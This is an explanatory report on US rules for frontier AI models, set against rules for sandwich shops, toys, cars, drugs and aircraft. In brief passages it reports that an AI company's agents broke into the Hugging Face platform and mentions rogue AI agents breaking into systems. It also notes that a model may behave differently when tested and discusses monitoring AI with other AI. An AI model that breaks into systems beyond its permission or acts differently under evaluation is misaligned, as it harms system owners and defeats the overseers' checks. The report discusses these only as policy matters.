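# Rules for frontier AI and for everyday products in the United States

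## What makes a rule binding, and the answer in brief

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of early December 2026, no federal statute in the United States sets safety rules specifically for them, though members of both parties have repeatedly proposed such rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. The companies that build frontier models are also subject to older laws that apply to everyone. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

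By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). More bills and drafts followed in the autumn. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

Critics say that a frontier model faces less regulation than a sandwich. Whether that is fair depends largely on what counts as regulation. News reports may describe a statute, a draft bill or a company's promise as "new AI rules", but only the statute can lead to a fine.

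### Which models and companies

Lawmakers have to turn "most capable" into a test that a court can apply. They usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Several laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second nonstop, would take nearly four months to perform that many.

The threshold is a rough proxy for danger. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research has identified models above the threshold as likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill mostly wanted it to cover the next generation of models. OpenAI then released o1-mini, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many frontier models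 at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear whether to count, for example, failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers, identified by their total spending on AI research or computing.

Some proposals use money to decide which AI systems a rule covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Another option is to test what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump issued on 2 June 2026, directs the National Security Agency to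 decide which models count as "covered frontier models" from a classified test of their hacking ability. The same model can meet one definition but not the other, and a rule doesn't apply to a model outside its definition, however dangerous that model turns out to be.

### The tools, from strictest to lightest

Governments have regulated risky products for a long time, and the proposals for AI mostly borrow from that stock.

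| Tool | What it means for the maker | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may sell the product | Lawn darts, which federal regulators banned in 1988 |
| Pre-market approval | The maker may not sell until a regulator has said yes | New prescription drugs |
| Third-party testing | An outside laboratory must test the product before sale | Children's toys |
| Self-certification | The maker itself declares that the product meets a legal standard | Cars |
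| Inspection | Officials visit and check how the maker works | Meat-packing plants |
| Disclosure | The maker must publish certain facts | Nutrition labels on packaged food |
| Incident reporting | The maker must tell a government body about dangerous events within a set time | Serious side effects of a medicine already on sale |
| Recall | The maker must repair or take back products already sold | Cars with faulty airbags |
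| Liability after harm | Injured people can sue for compensation | A ladder that collapses under its user |

The order is approximate and reflects how early the law intervenes and how much of the decision to sell stays with the maker, not how much the rule costs. A big recall can cost a car company far more than any laboratory test, and a lost lawsuit can bankrupt a firm that never needed permission to sell its product. Most products also fall under several of these tools at once. Self-certification is easy to underrate. Car makers certify their own cars, but the government writes the standard and can penalise a maker whose cars fail it.

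For AI, much of the argument is about whether the tools at the bottom of the table can replace those at the top. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that they cannot. Lawsuits, insurance and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population, so on this view only a check beforehand is useful. This seems right for harms of that size, but it does not show how likely they are or whether a check would catch them. For smaller harms, liability works for AI as it does for ladders.

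### What binds a company

A rule is binding when a public body or a court can enforce it with penalties or orders. Statutes are binding, and so are the regulations that agencies write under statutory authority.

A bill is not binding until it becomes law. To become federal law, it has to get through a committee, win a vote of the full House or Senate, and then pass the other chamber in identical wording. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a final vote. The President then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to start over. The current Congress ends in early January 2027.

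The AI Kill Switch Act is not binding unless it becomes law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported, although Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended.

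Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce it as a bill. The SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and a Republican have put forward, was at this stage when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with competing proposals on 4 December. Drafts can change a great deal. The FRONTIER Act, now one of the main House bills, grew out of a June draft that would have set aside state AI rules for three years. Its latest version would leave stronger state laws in force.

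Agreements with agencies bind only those who sign them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. A developer can decline without breaking the law.

Pledges are weaker still. In the September accord, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, or their deputies, promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump called it morally binding. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord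 on Thursday*. A company that misses the deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps the President's anger, but the accord imposes no fine.

President Biden obtained similar voluntary commitments in 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recalled. Such commitments do carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. That punishes the deception, so a company can avoid the problem by promising less.

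### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies and can require them to use powers they already have. It cannot create new powers over private companies, because those must come from the Constitution or Congress. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither source gave him that authority.

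A President who wants to impose duties on AI developers therefore needs a statute that authorizes them. In 2023, Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply, that required developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Using an old statute to create a full licensing system, rather than a reporting requirement, would be harder because courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of such economic and political importance.

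Trump's order of June 2026 stays well inside these limits. It gives agencies deadlines and asks them to design a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Just Security, a legal journal, observed that the President could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without existing statutory authority or a new law, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

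Ten days later, the government did invoke a legal power. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two of the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The export rule had in effect taken them off the US market. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that access would start to return on 1 July.

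So the executive branch can stop a particular model. Some observers conclude that the country already has unofficial licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in late June that the "voluntary" programme was an involuntary system of preapproval, citing the Fable shutdown and OpenAI's limited release of GPT 5.6 at the government's request. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since suggested that the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*.

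A developer that has seen a competitor's service go offline may well treat the framework as compulsory, but it still lacks most features of a licensing law. No statute specifies who must apply, what tests a model must pass or how a company can appeal. The framework is confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review or even whether one took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Anthropic's complaint in June was partly about this. The company believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

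The other weakness of executive measures is that they "can be undone as easily as they are made", as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* puts it. Biden's order, for example, was revoked.

### Three questions that get mixed up

People who argue about whether AI is "regulated" are often answering different questions.

Many existing laws apply to AI, including fraud law when the fraudster uses a chatbot. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Developers also face legal risk. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, named product-liability law as part of the framework for holding them to account. How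 far courts will extend product liability to the output of an AI model is much less certain. The FTC is also reportedly investigating OpenAI over an incident in July in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Some states have laws specifically for frontier AI, but the federal government does not. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers chiefly to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore said in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) that there was still no single, comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI.

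No federal law requires anyone outside the company to check a model before release. In the October interview that MeriTalk covered, Kupor said that developers must test their products before release and notify the government when problems arise, but no federal statute requires them to do so. Illinois comes closest among the states because it requires safety audits. Those audits review how a company manages risk, but people who compare AI with new drugs usually have in mind an examiner who decides whether a specific model can be released.

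The sandwich comparison is false if the question is whether any law applies to frontier AI. It is strongest on the question of outside checks, but even there it depends on how much checking a sandwich actually gets.

### Where the main camps stand

The disagreement over what Congress should do runs roughly along the table of tools.

- Those who want a ban include Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed permanently outlawing superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, and a campaign group called Irreplaceable that wants all frontier development to stop.
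- Supporters of testing and approval want a public authority to be able to say no before a model reaches users, whether through the licences in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act or the government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft.
- A more moderate camp, close to the FRONTIER Act, would have developers disclose their safety practices, report incidents and submit to independent verification organisations (private auditors that the government licenses), with a government power to stop a model in dangerous cases.
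- The Trump administration and its allies prefer voluntary testing and industry self-policing, because they fear that mandates would slow American companies down and hand an advantage to China.
- Civil libertarians at the Cato Institute worry most about unchecked executive power over AI companies, and want legal limits on the government as urgently as limits on the models.

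## How rules for AI compare with rules for sandwiches, toys, cars and drugs

The comparison between AI and sandwiches is easy to test, because anyone can look up how much checking a sandwich gets. But the people who made the comparison famous used it to argue for different rules, and some of those look much more like the rules for sandwiches than others do.

### Who made the comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, made the sandwich comparison at a London technology festival in September 2023. "Even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems," he told the audience, according to Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can’t agree*. He also asked whether they would board a plane that nobody had tested. The plane example suggests approval before use, but under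 Russell's proposal developers could release a model without permission. He wanted governments to draw red lines around certain behaviour, such as a system copying itself or hacking into someone's computer. A system that crossed a line would come off the market at once, and its developer would pay a fine of 10% of its annual revenue.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern AI, took the theme to a much larger audience in a TED talk in April 2025. The blogger mhnabil titled a post on the talk *Even a Sandwich Has More Rules Than AI*. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, Bengio (2025) recalled signing a 2023 letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months, which none of them did. He worried most about AI systems' growing ability to plan and act by themselves, and he wanted both regulation and a technical remedy. In another talk that month, *AI Catastrophic Risks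 & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed systems designed to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, which could monitor the systems that do pursue goals.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in 2024 that AI should have at least as much safety regulation as a carton of milk, but warned against burdensome paperwork that would drive up costs, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* (2024). He repeated the comparison to the BBC in October 2026 and added washing machines. The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* reports that he wanted independent evaluators, compulsory incident reports, an emergency brake, and a duty to tell the victim when a rogue AI agent breaks into a system.

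Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has compared the regulation of AI with that of sandwiches. At Davos in January 2026, he said that nobody in America may sell a single sandwich until a health inspector has approved the kitchen, according to Swissinfo's *En EEUU, la inteligencia artificial está menos regulada que un bocadillo*. At a panel that Senator Sanders held in April, Tegmark called AI "the only thing which is less regulated yet powerful than sandwiches", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

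Tegmark told the long version in July, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. In it, an inspector finds 18 rats in his New York kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. Tegmark offers to release three other products instead: an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots that he does not know how to control. The inspector has to admit that releasing them is legal. Tegmark concluded that the government should treat AI companies like drug makers and restaurants, and keep new systems off the market until they meet safety standards. In a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, published by Shapira, he spoke of an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration.

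Parts of the rat story misstate the law. A 1998 federal privacy statute requires services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting their personal information. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, includes extra protections for minors. Federal criminal law forbids knowingly helping an organisation acquire a biological weapon. But a company can release a general-purpose model without any outsider first checking whether a terrorist could use it to acquire such a weapon, and this part of the story matters most for frontier AI.

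### What a sandwich shop has to do

No federal agency licenses sandwich shops. The FDA writes a model code for states, counties and cities to adopt, but the model is neither federal law nor federal regulation, according to the preface to FDA's *Food Code* (2022). About 75 state and territorial agencies and more than 3,000 local departments license and inspect more than a million restaurants, shops and other outlets.

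The FDA (2024) reported that by the end of 2023 at least one agency in every state except California had adopted some edition of the code. California has its own retail food code. New York's health department, which oversees restaurants, had not adopted the model code either, so Tegmark's imaginary shop would have come under New York's own sanitary rules.

Under the model code, an owner who wants to build or convert a shop must send the plans to the local regulator for approval. The owner then needs a permit, and an inspector visits before opening day to check that the kitchen matches the plans. Once the shop is open, most perishable food must stay at or below 41°F (5°C) if cold and at or above 135°F (57°C) if hot. Chicken must reach 165°F (74°C) in the oven. Employees with vomiting or diarrhoea may not handle food. Inspectors return every six months by default, though many departments visit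 low-risk shops less often. If sewage backs up into the kitchen, the owner must close immediately and tell the regulator, who can suspend the permit on the spot.

Nobody has to approve a new sandwich before it is sold. A shop owner can invent one in the morning and sell it at lunch, provided perishable ingredients such as fish are kept cold enough and customers can find out about allergens such as peanuts.

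The code regulates ordinary sandwiches through general rules and inspections, but it requires something closer to advance approval for unusual processes. A shop that wants to cure its own ham, for example, needs special permission, called a variance, and usually has to submit a written plan that identifies where the process could go wrong and how the staff will control it. The plan includes the recipe, a flow diagram, staff training and what to do when something fails. The regulator typically has to judge the plan with no record of how that product has performed in that shop.

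Even in food, a company can decide for itself that a new additive is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and use it without telling the FDA. FDA's *Human Foods Program 2026 Priority Deliverables* (2026) confirms this and announces a plan to propose a rule that would require companies to notify the agency.

States also adopt the FDA Food Code unevenly. In 2023 South Dakota was still using the 1995 edition. Of the 62 state agencies that had adopted some edition, 35 had weakened at least one part of it. Henderson (2025) found in *11 States and Counting Have Adopted Most Recent FDA Food Code* that only seven states had an agency using the 2022 edition by the end of 2024. Oregon's agriculture department adopted that edition in July 2026, according to its *2026 ODA Retail Food Code Significant Changes* (2026). Two months later, Food Safety Magazine reported that the FDA had released the next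 edition.

Even with all these rules, the FDA estimates that foodborne disease causes about 48 million illnesses, 128,000 hospital stays and 3,000 deaths in the United States each year. Many of those cases start in home kitchens or on farms, where restaurant inspectors have no authority.

Smith's carton of milk is a stronger example than the sandwich. The Public Health Service's first model food ordinance, in 1924, covered milk, and dairies today must screen every tanker of raw milk for antibiotic residues before processing it. State officials also take their own samples, so outsiders test the milk itself as well as inspecting the premises.

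### Toys, toasters, cars, drugs and aircraft

The rules for other products vary much more than the slogan suggests.

Congress required outside testing of toys in 2008, after a run of recalls over lead paint. The maker or importer sends samples to a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), and the laboratory checks for hazards such as lead, certain plastic softeners and parts small enough to choke on. The company then issues a Children's Product Certificate, which lists the rules the toy meets and who tested it. It must repeat the tests periodically and whenever it changes the design or materials in a way that could affect the results. The laboratory only checks what is on the list, so it can certify the plastic and stuffing of a toy with a built-in chatbot without testing what the chatbot says. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that one such toy,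 a teddy bear, would discuss sexual topics and where to find knives.

No federal safety standard deals specifically with toasters, and no federal law requires a laboratory test before a household toaster goes on sale. Most toasters do meet private standards, largely because big retailers insist on it. The maker's main legal duties start when something goes wrong. It must report a serious hazard to the CPSC within 24 hours of learning about it, and the CPSC can seek a recall. Smith's washing machine is in much the same position in the United States, so most of the "safety rules" it has to meet there are industry standards.

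Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for brakes, crash protection and other features. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars from dealers and tests them. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the agency, and has to repair the cars for free. These rules already cover some AI. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update after NHTSA found that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive.

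New drugs and airliners need a regulator's approval. The FDA reviews trials in people before it lets a company sell a drug. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design but delegates much of the detailed checking to the manufacturer's employees. How well approval protects people depends on what the regulator knows. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding a new flight-control system, and two crashes of the plane killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

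| Product | Who checks before sale | Continuing duties | Who can stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich shop | Local regulator approves the plans and the kitchen, but not ordinary recipes | Temperature and hygiene rules, repeat inspections | Local regulator, by suspending the permit |
| Children's toy | A laboratory accepted by the CPSC | Repeat tests, hazard reports within 24 hours | CPSC, usually through a negotiated recall |
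| Toaster | Nobody under federal law; often a private laboratory because retailers ask | Hazard reports within 24 hours | CPSC, usually through a negotiated recall |
| Car | The maker, against federal standards | Defect reports within five working days, free repairs | NHTSA, by ordering a recall |
| New drug | FDA | Reports of side effects, factory inspections | FDA, by withdrawing approval |
| Airliner | FAA, with much of the work delegated to the maker | Malfunction reports, compulsory repairs | FAA, by grounding the aircraft |
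| Frontier AI model | Nobody by law; some developers let CAISI test models voluntarily | No specific federal duties; safety plans and incident reports in some states | No regulator under a federal AI safety statute; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |

Of the products in the table, the toaster is regulated most like frontier AI. Neither needs a permit or a mandatory test, though both have voluntary tests. But toaster makers must report hazards to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall, while AI developers have no such general duty. The commission's powers cover physical articles, so they probably do not extend to a chatbot on a website.

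### The general law that already reaches AI

The table leaves out laws that apply to nearly every business. The broadest is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair practices. Deception covers any claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. Unfairness has a stricter test. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits must not outweigh it.

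The FTC has used the unfairness test against an AI system. In December 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FTC usually cannot seek a fine for a first violation of the general ban. It gets an order instead, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

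Injured people can also sue. In a product liability case, they typically have to show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm. For years it was unclear whether software that produces text counts as a product. The first big test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the app's characters. At the Sanders panel, Tegmark described meeting her.

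The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury reached a verdict and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

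The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman also sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. Her case is more relevant to frontier risks than the others because she was not the one using the chatbot, and most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or bioweapon would also be bystanders. Those victims would face another obstacle, since courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for what a criminal does with its product.

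Medicine has the most developed sector rules. The FDA checks medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats disease, before they reach patients. As of June 2026 it had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI, according to Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins, Why Are We Preventing It From Reaching* (2026). For most AI devices, the maker has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which is a lighter test than the one for new drugs.

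Whether these rules apply depends on the maker's intended use of the product, not on how capable the underlying model is. A program that its maker sells for reading heart traces is a device, but a general chatbot that can discuss the same trace may not be. Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center explains in Federal News Network's *A lot of health AI isn’t where you think it is* (2026) that different bodies may regulate the same AI depending on where people use it. Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that he believes no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI.

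*The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), an opinion piece in The Progressive, complains that many mental-health chatbots reach the public as "wellness" products and so escape the usual scrutiny. It cites a study in which a language model underrated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. It proposes widening the definition of a medical device to include AI tools that can process health data. That would also cover a lot of harmless software, perhaps including any chatbot that can read a blood-test result.

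### Is the slogan true?

The laws above do apply to AI, so Tegmark went too far at Davos when he described American AI companies as completely unregulated. Russell's 2023 claim that sandwiches are "much more regulated" was safer because it only claimed a difference in degree. It also predates the state frontier AI laws.

No outsider has to check a frontier model before sale, but the same is true of toasters and largely true of cars. Sandwiches are only partly different, because an official checks the kitchen before the shop opens, and a kitchen is more like a developer's safety procedures than like a model. Similar rules for AI would require companies to have a permit, an approved safety plan and regular inspections, and would let officials shut them down, but companies could still release new models without asking. Tegmark wants a stricter rule, closer to the one for drugs, under which a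 company would have to prove each new system safe. The fact that sandwich shops need permits does little to support that rule.

The gap in AI law is wider elsewhere in the table. Unlike car makers, AI developers have no federal safety standard to certify against and face no agency with a clear power to order recalls. Someone could accept self-certification for AI and still think AI has too few rules compared with cars.

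The most serious version of the slogan is that rules should be stricter where the potential harm is greater, judging by how many people could be hurt, how likely that is, whether the damage can be undone, and whether the victims chose the risk. A bad sandwich makes a few people ill, and most of them recover. A failure of a very capable AI system could hurt people who never used it, and if the worst fears are right, it could kill everyone. On this view, AI should be regulated more than sandwiches but is currently regulated less.

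How AI compares with everyday products depends heavily on the worst case. Foodborne disease kills about 3,000 Americans a year. Laws on frontier AI often define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and 60 disasters with 50 deaths each would match one year of food poisoning. No AI disaster like that has happened. But a yearly chance of only about one in 110,000 that a catastrophe kills the whole US population would mean as many expected deaths as food poisoning causes. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Tegmark thinks the risk of civilisational collapse is higher still. Anyone who takes estimates even remotely like these seriously will find the present rules far too light, though people who regard them as guesswork can reasonably disagree, given the record so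 far.

Besides the probability, people dispute whether a rule would lower the risk enough to justify its cost. The 3,000 deaths from food remain after a century of regulation. The number would presumably be higher without it, though nobody can test this.

American law has never regulated products in close proportion to their risks. Road crashes kill more than ten times as many people as food does, yet carmakers certify their own cars, while airliners, which kill very few people, need approval. (Drivers cause many of those road deaths, and approving the cars would not prevent them.) The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, used to illustrate the problem with packaged ham and cheese sandwiches. The Department of Agriculture inspected makers of open-faced sandwiches daily, while the FDA inspected makers of sandwiches with two slices of bread about once every five years. Scandals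 and bureaucratic history explain many of these mismatches. Sandwiches might have too much law, so an argument that AI has too little has to rest on the risks of AI, not just on a comparison with sandwiches.

Keeping rules in proportion to risk can also mean making them lighter. Townhall objects to treating a tool that flags a nodule on a scan the same as a frontier model that could help engineer a pathogen just because both are "AI". Cohen makes the point more carefully. He says that sending every medical AI through the FDA's full process would often be too slow and expensive, but that many of these products could harm the public more than the average device if they perform badly. Both arguments favour rules that single out the most dangerous systems, as laws aimed at frontier models roughly try to do.

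### Known hazards and measurable limits

The main objection to the comparison is that food is easy to regulate. Investigators of outbreaks keep finding the same five causes, which the Food Code lists: food held at the wrong temperature, undercooking, dirty equipment, unsafe suppliers and poor hygiene. Regulators can write a rule for each, and an inspector can enforce the most important ones with a thermometer. Inspectors would have no comparable tool for AI, because there is no agreed threshold above which a model becomes dangerous, and researchers cannot yet trace most harmful behaviour to a cause inside the model that an inspector could look for.

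Some speakers at Russell's 2023 event raised related doubts. David van Weel, a NATO official, wanted quick regulation but warned that rules based on the AI of the day would be obsolete within two years. Roeland Decorte, who runs an AI start-up, told Taylor that regulators would never have the expertise to know what is in an individual algorithm. A temperature limit for chicken does not go out of date in this way, because chicken, unlike AI, does not change every few months.

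Supporters of regulation reply that aviation and nuclear regulators had to act before they had much of a safety record to go on. A new type of airliner has no accident statistics. The FAA approves it based on analysis, ground tests and flight tests, and expects the maker to show that any failure that would destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which conventionally means a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. That rate is too low to confirm by watching planes fly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups.

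Nuclear regulators had even less information to work with. The government began licensing commercial reactors in the 1950s, but no full study of the likelihood of a serious accident appeared until 1975. In the meantime it relied on wide safety margins, backup systems and thick containment buildings, so that a mistake in the calculations would not necessarily release radiation. Russell also compared AI to nuclear power, saying it was not "anti-physics" to point out that a nuclear plant could explode if nobody took care of it.

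This is a good answer to the claim that a regulator needs known hazards and exact limits before it can act. It is a weaker argument that AI could be approved the same way now. Aircraft engineers understood lift and metal fatigue, and could test a wing until it broke. Reactor designers knew the physics of the chain reaction. Both could divide the machine into parts, estimate how each would fail and add up the results. Engineers can't divide a neural network this way, and it may also behave differently when it is being tested, so a one-in-a-billion figure for a frontier model would be close to meaningless today.

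Many ordinary safety rules do not require an agreed measure of danger. A regulator can require a developer to report accidents, keep records, let inspectors in and have a working way to shut a system down. A nuclear reactor's containment building is also a useful model, because a developer can limit what a system can reach even when it cannot predict what the system will do. A shop that wants to cure its own ham has to explain in writing to an official what could go wrong and how it will respond. The official can judge that plan without having seen the ham made there, because the science of curing meat is old and well tested. An AI company could write the same kind of plan today, but the person reading it would have much less to check it against.

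## State laws that already bind frontier developers

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to write a safety plan before training a model and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then let companies decide whether to release their models.

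### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, plus some expensive modified versions. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The public would have seen a redacted version of the protocol, and the state's Attorney General could have requested the full version.

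Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep enough detail about the tests for outsiders to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could have done neither.

Even under SB 1047, no official would have examined a model before its release. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and a senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. This would have been self-certification, as with cars, but without a technical standard to meet. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its precautions with those of developers with similarly powerful models.

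Under the bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a company to stop breaking the law. If a violation hurt someone or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and made cloud companies identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model.

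Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, so it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

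OpenAI's o1-mini, released less than three weeks before the veto, supports Newsom's point about small models. But exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and also applies regardless of the setting in which people use a model. His objections to the threshold therefore don't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. The bills differ mainly in what they require of companies above the threshold.

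### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

The law counts the computing used to train a model and to fine-tune or otherwise change it later, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

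A large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

The company, not the state, sets the danger thresholds in its plan, and SB 53 doesn't require it to promise to hold back a model that crosses them. The company can also weaken the plan later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable, it gives the company a reason to promise less. Publishing the plans limits this a little, since journalists, customers and legislators can compare them and notice when one gets weaker.

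When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report covering basics such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so. Developers can publish the report when they release the model, so nobody outside the company has to read it before release.

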